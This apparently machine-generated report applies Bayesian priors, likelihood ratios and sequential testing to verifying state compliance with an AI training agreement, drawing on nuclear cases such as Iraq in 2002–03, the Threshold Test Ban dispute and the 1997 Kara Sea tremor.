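A might therefore look at B itself, starting with what B would gain by cheating. In 2020 a US government report found that Russia was complying with only one of its arms control treaties, New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. A senior official explained to The Washington Times (2020) that New START did not constrain the build-up Russia wanted. If that is right, Russia's compliance with New START was a poor guide to whether it would obey a limit that did constrain it. For AI the gain is exceptionally hard to estimate. A government that expects superintelligent AI to bring lasting dominance has an enormous incentive to cheat, while one that expects to lose control of it has none, and A may not know which view B's leaders hold. The gain also depends on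 how likely A is to catch and punish B, so the amount of evidence A demands before acting affects how likely B is to cheat.

B's past conduct is another possible basis for estimating how likely it was to cheat. In China's case, smugglers have sent large numbers of restricted American AI chips into the country, and C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 such shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The trade broke American export controls, which China had never agreed to observe. It is evidence of what dealers will do for money and perhaps of what Beijing will tolerate, but it does not show whether Beijing would break a promise of its own.

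The smuggling is more informative about capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. It expects further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, a hundred times the 10,000 that B would need for a secret eight-month run.

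A lack of capacity can lower the prior probability that a state cheated, since a state with no spare chips cannot train a large model in secret. Having the capacity cannot raise that probability very far, because many states can do things they don't intend to do. Judgments about capacity can also be wrong. According to *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), most theories of how nuclear weapons spread imply that a country as poor and as exposed to attack as North Korea should have failed to build the bomb.

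### How a prior goes wrong

Analysts may count the same fact in the prior and again as new evidence. Suppose an official has heard about B's windowless building and therefore puts the chance of cheating at 17 percent. When satellite images then show the building, the official multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio of 4. The odds rise from 4/19 to 16/19, and the posterior is 46 percent, which is high enough to justify sanctions only because the building was counted twice. A missing consignment of chips can also be counted twice if it first raises A's estimate of B's capacity and is then treated as new evidence. A can guard against this by recording the prior, and the facts behind it, before the monitoring reports come in.

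A needs to know the chance that a violation is under way today, which can be confused with the chance that B will start one this year. A can estimate the first by multiplying the yearly rate by how long a violation lasts, in years. If B has a 5 percent chance each year of starting a secret training run, and the run takes 12 months, the chance that one is under way on a given day is about 5 percent. If the run takes two months, the chance is about 0.8 percent, and the evidence threshold rises from 4.75 to about 30, even though the shorter run is more dangerous because it leaves less time to respond.

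The nuclear record needs the same adjustment. Seven of 185 states cheated at some point in about 50 years. If each programme lasted ten years, on average fewer than 1 percent of members were cheating at any one time.

Some models estimate the risk that a secret programme will go undetected over a planning period, rather than the probability that a state is cheating now. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) multiplies the rate at which states attempt such a programme by the chance that each attempt escapes detection, then adds up the result over the period. With a 2 percent chance of an attempt each year and a 90 percent chance of detection, the risk of an undetected attempt over ten years is 10 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 percent. That figure may help a government decide how much to spend on monitoring, but it is unsuitable as a prior for interpreting today's satellite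 image because it would double if the government planned for twenty years instead of ten.

A prior can also be so high that evidence barely lowers it, and at 100 percent no finding can lower it at all. Suppose an honest B would pass an inspection 80 percent of the time and a guilty B 20 percent of the time, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. An official who began at 30 percent would drop to about 10 percent after one clean inspection and would no longer favour sanctions. One who began at 99 percent would still be at 96 percent, and would need five independent clean inspections to fall below 20 percent.

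Few officials say they are 100 percent sure that B is cheating, but they can reach the same position by treating every clean inspection as proof that B hides things well. Skilful concealment is a good reason to give a clean result little weight, because it brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. However, if finding a secret training run would raise A's suspicion, looking and not finding one must lower it, at least slightly. With A's current monitoring, a case that raises no alarm should reduce a prior of 5 percent to about 2 percent. Visible obstruction, such as turning inspectors away at the gate, is a finding in its own right and may well be more common among the guilty.

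### Iraq, 2002–03

American intelligence agencies made two of these mistakes before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They double-counted evidence, and they held a prior that contrary findings could not lower. In a joint National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, the agencies concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. All of this was wrong. President George W. Bush appointed a commission to find out why, led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge. It reported in 2005.

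The analysts had little fresh information, so they started from Iraq's history. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, they knew that Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for stocks Iraq had once declared. They also remembered underestimating Iraq's nuclear program. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that it had been far closer than almost anyone had expected. The commission complained that the analysts' suspicion that Iraq still had banned weapons "hardened into a presumption", so that they in effect demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have them. It did not object to the suspicion itself.

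Analysts then treated missing evidence as evidence of concealment. Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. They had asked whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the purchase would have been if Iraq had only wanted rockets, and it would have been quite probable.

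Analysts also double counted evidence. Nearly all the intelligence on the mobile biological plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his stories fitted what they already believed. His reports then seemed to confirm the beliefs that had made him credible. The President's daily intelligence briefing had a similar effect, because a run of short reports on one subject looked like mounting confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

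In 1997, analysts estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb, but they could not tell whether that period had already begun. Five years later, most agencies told the President that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, with aluminium tubes as their main evidence.

In its letter to the President, the WMD Commission blamed poor intelligence collection, serious analytical errors and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Arms Control Today noted that a Senate committee had already reached similar conclusions about the presumption of concealment.

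Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, was more wary of hindsight. In *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), a review of the British inquiry into the war, he observed that if Saddam had turned out to have active weapons programmes, few people would have cared that the agencies had been too certain or had not examined their assumptions. He also argued that more inspections could never have proved that Iraq had disarmed.

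Jervis was puzzled that neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates in the last month before the invasion, when Iraq was finally cooperating and the inspectors were finding no weapons programmes. He conjectured that, at least on the American side, intelligence officers had realised by the end of 2002 that war was coming whatever they reported, and had more or less stopped doing serious work. If he was right, the evidence no longer affected the decision, and a better prior would not have prevented the war.

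Defenders of the agencies reply that the estimate was reasonable given what the agencies knew. They argue that no one could have concluded from Saddam's record that he had no such weapons. Other countries' intelligence services made the same mistake. The WMD Commission accepted this defense "only in part". It agreed that the hypothesis was sensible, and that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew of some of his decisions to disarm. But it thought the agencies could have come closer to the truth and should have admitted how weak their evidence was. Silberman told PBS that the suspicion was "not unreasonable", but he criticized the lack of good evidence for it.

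The commission has the stronger argument, because a high prior can still fall well short of near-certainty. Suppose an analyst had put the chance of hidden weapons at 80 percent when inspectors returned in November 2002, and thought the inspectors had a 60 percent chance of finding any that existed. When they found nothing, the odds that Iraq had weapons should have fallen from 4 to 1 to 1.6 to 1 (4 × 0.4 = 1.6), or about 62 percent. The analyst could still have thought Iraq was probably guilty, but a government that needed to be 90 percent sure before invading would have moved further from that threshold as the inspections went on.

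### When the prior is only a range

A can decide without settling the argument about the prior if the lowest and highest priors its officials are willing to defend lead to the same decision. To check, it can compute the evidence threshold at each. If those priors are 1 and 30 percent, the thresholds are likelihood ratios of 24.75 and 0.58. A suspicion score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 55, which exceeds both thresholds and so justifies sanctions. A score of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.37, which is too low to justify them under either prior. The choice of prior changes the decision only for scores between 0.73 and 2.60. About 77 percent of honest states would score outside that range, but only 37 percent of violators would.

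B's building has a likelihood ratio of 4, which is inside the band. The formula can be rearranged to find the prior that would make this evidence just sufficient. The prior odds would have to be F/M divided by the likelihood ratio, or 0.25/4 = 1/16, which is a prior of about 6 percent. The officials can then argue about the simpler question of whether B was more than 6 percent likely to be cheating before the images arrived.

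Suppose the officials discuss the prior and narrow the range to between 4 and 10 percent. The threshold ratio is now 6 at the low end and 2.25 at the high end, so they still disagree about whether the building alone justifies sanctions. If the missing chips are an independent clue and raise the ratio to 8, sanctions are justified at both ends of the range, and the officials no longer need to agree on the prior.

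If they cannot narrow the range, A could average the two figures. Averaging 1 and 30 percent gives a prior of 15.5 percent and a threshold of about 1.4, so the building would be enough evidence. But averaging gives officials a reason to exaggerate. If the more suspicious official said 60 percent instead of 30, the average would rise to 30.5 percent, and A would impose sanctions without any evidence.

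It is safer to work out what further evidence would bring both officials to the same decision. The building already contributes a factor of 4, so another independent clue with a ratio of at least 6.2 would take the total past 24.75 and persuade even the official who began at 1 percent to act. To persuade the other official to wait, A would need B to pass an inspection that an honest state would be sure to pass and a guilty one would have at most a one-in-seven chance of passing.

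## How strong the monitoring evidence is

The running example has so far assumed the strength of A's evidence, giving the building a likelihood ratio of 4 and the chip shortfall a ratio of 2. A real government would have to measure each indicator's hit rate and false-alarm rate, which together give the likelihood ratio of an alarm.

A clean result has a likelihood ratio too. It is the share of violations that the check misses, divided by the share of honest cases that it passes:

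ratio of an alarm = hit rate / false-alarm rate

ratio of a clean result = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose one check catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest states. An alarm then has a ratio of 9, and a clean result has a ratio of 0.11. A second check catches only 20 percent of violations but wrongly flags just 1 percent of honest states, which gives ratios of 20 and 0.81. If A initially puts the chance of a violation at 5 percent, an alarm from the second check raises that estimate to 51 percent, compared with 32 percent for the first. But a clean result from the second check lowers it only to about 4 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for the first. A government looking for grounds to act should therefore ask first how often a check flags honest states. If it wants reassurance, it should ask what share of violations the check catches.

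### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have put numbers on these rates for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. It starts from a "significant quantity" of missing material, which its current *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. The glossary also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The 2001 edition paired these estimates with goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

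| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they take samples. Suppose a plant stores plutonium in 100 containers of 2 kilograms each. A significant quantity would fill four of them. The IAEA's formula for the number of containers to check is

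n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, D is the number that would have to be empty, and β is the chance of missing all the empty ones that inspectors will accept. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the four, they must check 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 44 containers. A 50 percent chance takes 16 containers and a 20 percent chance takes 6. The IAEA commonly uses these three levels, which it calls high, medium and low. It warns that the real hit rate can be lower, because an inspector may pick the right container and still fail to measure that something is wrong.

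The agency also decides in advance how often its statistics may wrongly suggest that an honest plant has lost material. The 2022 glossary gives 1 percent as an example, and the 2001 edition said 5 percent or less. If A's prior is 5 percent and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the three levels are worth very different amounts:

| Hit rate | Ratio of an alarm | Posterior after an alarm | Ratio of a clean result | Posterior after a clean result |
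|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 83% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 72% | 0.51 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 20 | 51% | 0.81 | 4.1% |

If the false-alarm rate were 5 percent, the alarm in the top row would have a ratio of 18 instead of 90, but the strength of a clean result as evidence would barely change.

Plants that process powders and liquids are harder to monitor because inspectors have no fixed set of items to count. The operator adds up what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with what is there. The two figures never match exactly, since every measurement has some error. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 2.2 kilograms, an alarm set to go off when more than 5.1 kilograms seem to be missing will flag 1 percent of honest plants and catch 90 percent of 8-kilogram losses. If the standard deviation is 8 kilograms, the threshold must rise to 18.6 kilograms to keep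 false alarms at 1 percent, and the alarm will catch only 9 percent of 8-kilogram losses. The signal detection measure d′ falls from 3.6 in the first case to 1 in the second.

An IAEA alarm starts an investigation, and the agency says it keeps the false-alarm rate low to limit the number of discrepancies its staff must look into. In the better-measured plant, a result exactly at the cut-off is about six times as likely if the plant is diverting plutonium as if it is not. If one plant in 1,000 were diverting plutonium, that result would raise the probability of diversion at this plant to only 0.6 percent. That is too weak to justify sanctions, but it may be enough to send an inspector back with a better instrument.

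Repeating a measurement reduces only some errors. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next and partly cancel out, so the average of ten weighings is more reliable than a single weighing. But if the scale always reads heavy, all ten weighings will be too high. The IAEA calls this a systematic error, and it can make honest behaviour look like a violation every time.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

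A systematic error of this kind contributed to American accusations that the Soviet Union was breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited both countries' underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the explosive yield of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit.

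The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, examined the evidence in 1988 and explained that scientists had used American and French tests to work out how seismic waves relate to an explosion's yield, then calibrated that relationship for the American test site in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked much larger than an equal one in Nevada unless analysts corrected for the difference.

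The estimates also contained random error. Officials commonly described them as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that the true yield would lie between half and double the best estimate in 95 cases out of 100. A state that conducts ten tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit can therefore expect about five estimates above it. All ten would fall below the limit only about once in a thousand times. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to break the limit.

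Suppose A treats any estimate above 200 kilotons as an alarm, and compares a permitted test of 150 kilotons with a forbidden one of 300. With only the random error, the alarm goes off for 21 percent of the permitted tests and 87 percent of the forbidden ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.2. Suppose the rock also makes every explosion look one and a half times as large as it is. The alarm then goes off for 63 percent of permitted tests and 99 percent of forbidden ones, and the ratio falls to 1.6. Analysts who don't know about the bias will still think the ratio is 4.2.

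More data would make their mistake worse. If B conducts ten honest tests at 150 kilotons, the biased estimates will average about 225. Averaging ten results shrinks the random error to a factor of about 1.25, so an analyst who ignored the bias would calculate that an honest state had only about a 1-in-7,000 chance of producing an average that high. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly pointed out that three independent methods of estimating a yield, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of 1.5. Combining methods reduces only random error, though, and a bias remains until someone calibrates the site.

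*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, disputed the correction. It argued that the Carter administration had introduced "path bias assumptions" in 1977, and so lowered its yield estimates, rather than challenge Moscow directly. It also argued that analysts could compare tests at the same site with great accuracy, and that the pattern strongly suggested violations. Such comparisons can show which test was the largest, but not whether it exceeded 150 kilotons unless the yield of at least one test is known, because the same rock inflates all the estimates. The statistical studies that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

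The best remedy was a measurement whose errors had a different cause. In the CORRTEX method, for example, engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushes it. The office considered calibrating the test sites with a method like this the most useful step available. Each government measured an explosion at the other's test site in 1988, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Scientific evidence of the bias had been available since the 1970s, but according to Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, changing the American government's procedures took more than ten years of wrangling.

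### The Kara Sea tremor

On 16 August 1997, a small tremor shook the floor of the Kara Sea near Novaya Zemlya, a Russian Arctic island with a nuclear test site. The year before, Russia had signed the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, CIA analysts told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion. When American officials asked Russia whether it had secretly tested a weapon, Russia denied it and demanded an apology.

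Richards and Kim thought the evidence was straightforward. An automatic system had located the tremor about an hour after it happened, and specialists confirmed within days that it was at sea, where the water is about 400 metres deep. Every reasonable estimate of the location was offshore, even allowing for the margin of error. A secret test there would have needed a huge drilling operation, and there was no sign of one.

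The seismic waves also suggested an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards and produces strong pressure waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides sideways, produces relatively more shear waves. The nearest monitoring station was out of action that day, but a station in northern Finland had recorded both the tremor and earlier Soviet nuclear tests. Compared with those tests, the tremor had weak pressure waves. The two kinds of wave also arrived about eight seconds further apart than they would have from an explosion at the test site, so the tremor had happened farther from the station. A smaller tremor followed about four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake.

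Even so, spokesmen for the State and Defense Departments said at the end of August that the event had "explosive characteristics", and other officials still called it unresolved in late September. In November the CIA (1997) announced that an independent panel had found that the tremor was not nuclear and almost certainly had no connection with Russia's activities at the test site. The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion, but the treaty bans only nuclear explosions, so compliance did not depend on the answer. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) noted that the government had taken more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, even though the location alone strongly supported an earthquake.

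The first suspicion was reasonable. The panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at the test site in mid-August, and that activity was a reason to pay attention to a tremor nearby. But once analysts knew that the tremor was about 130 kilometres from the site, its likelihood ratio was far below 1, because a test at the site would almost never produce a signal that appeared to come from so far away. The location should have removed most of the suspicion the activity had raised.

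Officials may have had other reasons for being slow to withdraw the accusation. The October 1997 Washington Post article *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* reported that some officials and scientists blamed distrust of Russian activity near the site and the reluctance of the CIA and senior policymakers to admit a mistake. The CIA defended its speed, saying it had met the short deadlines policymakers expected. Richards and Kim acknowledged the difficulty, since officials may need an answer at once while the best data arrive days or weeks later. A government can allow for this by treating its first estimate as provisional and saying in advance which data would change it.

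### Measured accuracy of AI monitoring

A seismologist in 1997 could compare a new signal with recordings of dozens of confirmed nuclear tests. Nobody has a comparable record of confirmed violations of an AI agreement, because no such agreement exists. Researchers can still test parts of the monitoring, for instance by checking whether satellite images reveal data centres whose locations they already know.

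*How to Catch a GPU* reports one such test, of a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every facility in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It missed all four smaller facilities, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show that detection is hopeless below 10 megawatts, since a classifier that caught half of such sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The finding for large facilities also comes from this single analysis, and *How to Catch a GPU* gives no false-alarm rate for it. Without that rate, a 100 percent hit rate does not yield a likelihood ratio, because a classifier that labelled every building a data centre would have the same hit rate.

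The paper gives some indication of how often ordinary buildings might be mistaken for data centres. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. If every 10-megawatt data centre had such a tower, finding one on a small building would have a likelihood ratio of about 33 (1 / 0.03) in favour of a data centre. But among a million small ordinary buildings, a 3 percent rate would still produce 30,000 false matches, so analysts would also need to look at the size and arrangement of the towers. The 3 percent figure comes from American buildings, so it would need to be checked before being used in another country.

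A more basic limitation is that the classifier recognises data centres, not banned training runs. B's building might be a secret training site or an ordinary cloud facility, and a good classifier would flag both, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of which one the building is. The alarm becomes evidence of a violation only when combined with something else, such as B's failure to declare the building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a similar caution from Epoch AI, which maps large data centres from public sources, that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave researchers "in the dark about who uses it". Searching a whole country for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture of the right place. Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to find, and that many facilities below 100 megawatts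 could add up to significant computing power.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Chips in constant use draw a steady load day and night, which distinguishes them from offices and shops but not from aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories or cryptocurrency mines. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and nearly all of them would presumably be legal under an agreement like A and B's. The paper gives neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate for power data.

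Researchers have traced 78 percent of the world's AI chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are attributable to China, though not to a particular company, and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. These figures don't measure the chance that chip tracking would detect B diverting 10,000 chips, or how often an honest country's records would show a gap of that size through bad bookkeeping. A needs both of those rates to judge how strongly a shortfall suggests diversion.

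Other methods would check what known chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One relies on security features inside the chips. Another uses external devices to intercept the data passing between chips, and a third uses external sensors to measure such things as power use. Software could then judge from these signals whether the chips were training a large model or doing something else, a task called workload classification. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. According to Baker and colleagues, many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested in 2025, so the error rates in real use were unknown. *How to Catch a GPU*, which surveys workload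 classification a year later, gives no error rates for it either.

Inspectors could also check known chips by re-running declared work. B would declare what a data centre had computed, and inspectors would repeat a random part of the work on chips they trusted and compare the results. Suppose B declares 1,000 pieces of work and 20 of them are false. By the IAEA's formula, inspectors must repeat 109 pieces to have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. But honest results may not match exactly, because chips can perform the same calculation in a different order and round differently. If that causes a false mismatch in one honest piece out of 1,000, an honest B has a 10 percent chance of at least one mismatch among the 109. If it happens in one piece out of 100, the chance is 67 percent.

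| False mismatches per honest piece | Chance of an alarm if B is honest | Ratio of an alarm | Ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 1.5 | 0.1 |

In the second row, a single mismatch is almost no evidence against B, but a clean result is as reassuring as in the first row. Inspectors could make a mismatch more informative by repeating any piece that failed to match, provided that whatever caused a false alarm the first time would not also affect the second attempt. These rates are invented, and developers would have to measure the real ones on the chips and software that the agreement covers.

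Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblowers and interviews as unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are, and how well they can lie. They give national intelligence the same rating. A state can still make its assumptions about whistleblowers explicit. If 100 people knew about a secret training run and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one report. If 5 percent of honest states were also falsely reported in a year, a report would have a likelihood ratio of about 13 and a year of silence a ratio of about 0.39. The weak point is the assumption that the 100 people decide independently. If they all trust the same leadership or fear the same police, they may all stay silent, which makes silence much weaker evidence of compliance than 0.39 suggests.

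For most of these sources, then, A would have to use estimates, whereas the IAEA has a chosen standard. A could improve its estimates by pointing its satellites and sensors at its own data centres, some training large models and some not, and counting the mistakes. Such a trial would cost little compared with a wrongful embargo, although A would still have to check that B's buildings, chips and record-keeping were similar enough to its own for the results to apply.

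### Clues that share a cause

A rarely has to rely on one source. Suppose the power company's records show that B's undeclared building draws a heavy load day and night, which is five times as likely if B is cheating as if it is not. A then obtains infrared satellite images showing that the building gives off heat day and night. Taken alone, that heat would be four times as likely if B is cheating. If the two clues were independent, their ratios would multiply to 20, and the odds that B is cheating would rise from 1/19 to 20/19, a posterior probability of 51 percent.

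But nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so a building that draws 10 megawatts around the clock must give off about 10 megawatts of heat. The infrared images therefore add nothing to the first clue. The ratio stays at 5, and the posterior is 5/24, or 21 percent.

Most pairs of clues fall somewhere between these extremes. The second clue's ratio should then come only from cases where the first is already present. Imagine 2,000 states, of which 100 are cheating. The first clue appears in 50 of the cheating states and 190 of the honest ones:

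| | Cheating states | Honest states | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clue only considered | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| Both clues, if independent | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| Both clues, if they partly overlap | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Both clues, if the second repeats the first | 50 | 190 | 21% |

In the third row, the second clue appears in 90 percent of the cheating states that show the first clue and in 50 percent of the honest states that do, so its likelihood ratio is 1.8 instead of 4. All these posteriors exceed the 20 percent that A requires for sanctions. A response that required guilt to be more likely than innocence would be justified only if the clues were independent.

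Analysts can test whether two clues overlap by asking whether one innocent explanation would produce both. A busy cloud facility would explain both the electricity use and the heat, but not a report from an engineer inside the building describing a secret training run. That report would therefore be largely independent of the power records, though less so if the engineer had read about the records in a newspaper and inferred the training run from them.

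Clues can also be independent for one question and not for another. *How to Catch a GPU* treats satellite images and power records as independent, since a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. That is reasonable for finding data centres. But if A already suspects that the building is a data centre and wants to know whether it is breaking the rules, the cooling equipment in the images and the power load both result from the building containing a lot of chips. Counting them separately would then exaggerate the case against B.

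The same question applies to Baker and colleagues' six layers, which they call largely independent. With each layer catching half of all violations, the six together would catch 98 percent if their failures were independent, but only half if they all failed in the same cases. The real figure is probably in between. For example, the three layers that depend on people would all work less well if staff were afraid to talk. Adding layers, even independent ones, also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1 percent of honest states, about 6 percent of honest states will set off at least one of the six. An alarm from one unspecified layer would then be about 17 times as likely from a violator as from an honest state, compared with 50 times for an alarm from a single layer working alone. A should therefore record which layers raised an alarm and which did not.

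### The weakest check

Several checks on the same way of breaking the agreement make a violator more likely to be caught. For example, a violator who must pass six inspections to use a declared data centre is more likely to be caught than one who must pass only one. But checks on one route don't help catch a violator who uses another. Even very good cameras in B's declared data centres won't help A detect a violation in a building it has never heard of.

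*How to Catch a GPU* divides the monitoring of AI chips into three tasks: ensuring that chips in monitored facilities do only permitted work, ensuring that new chips end up in those facilities, and finding existing chips outside them. According to the paper, the first two are feasible in principle, partly because so few companies can make advanced chips, though some components of these tasks remain unsolved. The paper predicts that the third will fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

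Suppose the checks on these three routes have hit rates of 90, 80 and 20 percent, and each wrongly flags 1 percent of honest states. If cheats were equally likely to take each route, the checks would catch 63 percent of them, and a clean report on all three would lower A's estimate from 5 percent to 1.9 percent. But if every cheat took the third route, hidden sites, the checks would catch little more than 20 percent, and a clean report would lower A's estimate only to 4.1 percent. In that case, raising the hit rate at declared sites from 90 to 99 percent would make no difference, while raising it at hidden sites from 20 to 50 percent would lower A's estimate after a clean report to 2.6 percent.

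A regime is about as strong as its weakest check in the sense that the weakest check limits how far a clean report can reassure A. It does not weaken evidence of a violation found by another check. If cameras in a declared data centre record a banned training run, that evidence is just as strong however badly A searches for hidden buildings. A regime with one poor check can therefore still justify sanctions when it finds something, even if a clean report is only weak evidence of compliance.

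The checks also affect one another, so the rule is only approximate. If chip tracking works, no new chips can reach a hidden site, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden chips would matter mainly when the agreement begins. Any chips B had hidden by then would age, and B could not add to them. A low hit rate matters less on a route that allows only a small or slow violation, so A should compare routes by what B could achieve by cheating on each, as well as by the chance of catching it.

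Better training methods, by contrast, make a secret site harder to detect. The banned model in the running example takes 60 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over eight months. B's secret site would therefore draw about 10 megawatts, which is roughly where Clymer's classifier begins to succeed. If researchers found a way to train the same model with 6 million chip-hours, B could finish in the same time with 1,000 chips drawing about 1 megawatt. The three facilities closest to that size in Clymer's sample drew 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2 megawatts, and the classifier missed all three. Even with equally good satellites and software, a search that found nothing would give A much weaker evidence that B was complying.

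## How remaining breakout time changes the threshold

State A can often collect more evidence before deciding whether to sanction B, though this report has so far assumed that it must decide at once. Waiting reduces the risk of a mistake, but if B is cheating, it also uses up time in which sanctions could still work. How sure A should be before acting at once therefore depends on B's remaining breakout time, the time B still needs to reach the banned capability.

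Suppose A can order a further test of B's building, independent of the satellite images that left A with a posterior of 17 percent. The test raises an alarm in 80 percent of cases if B is cheating and in 10 percent if B is honest, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a clean result has a ratio of 0.22 (20/90). An alarm would raise A's posterior to 63 percent, far above the action probability of 20 percent, and a clean result would lower it to about 4 percent. A should wait for the result if it will arrive in time.

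### Wald's two boundaries

The theory of when to stop collecting evidence grew out of a complaint by Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy during the Second World War. The Navy's standard way of comparing two projectile designs required a fixed number of firings, and Schuyler objected that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was better. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out his solution, the sequential probability ratio test.

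After each observation, Wald's test allows three choices: accept the hypothesis, reject it or keep observing. The tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far and stops when the product crosses an upper or a lower boundary. If α is the false-alarm rate the tester will tolerate, and β is the share of violations the tester is willing to miss, the boundaries are approximately

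upper boundary = (1 − β) / α

lower boundary = β / (1 − α)

For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent, the upper and lower thresholds are 0.9/0.05 = 18 and 0.1/0.95 = 0.105. If A could repeat its further test, two alarms would give a likelihood ratio of 64, and A would conclude that B was cheating. Two clean results would give 0.05, and A would clear B. One alarm and one clean result would give 1.8, which is between the thresholds, so A would keep testing.

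The actual error rates are usually lower than the chosen ones because the last observation tends to move the product well past the boundary. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests with these two boundaries and found error rates of 1.2 and 2.2 percent, with an average of 1.6 observations per test.

Wald's method also saves time. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Suppose A receives a weekly report that distinguishes violators from honest states poorly, with a d′ of 0.5. A fixed-length test would need 35 weeks to reach error rates of 5 and 10 percent, while Wald's would take about 20 weeks on average.

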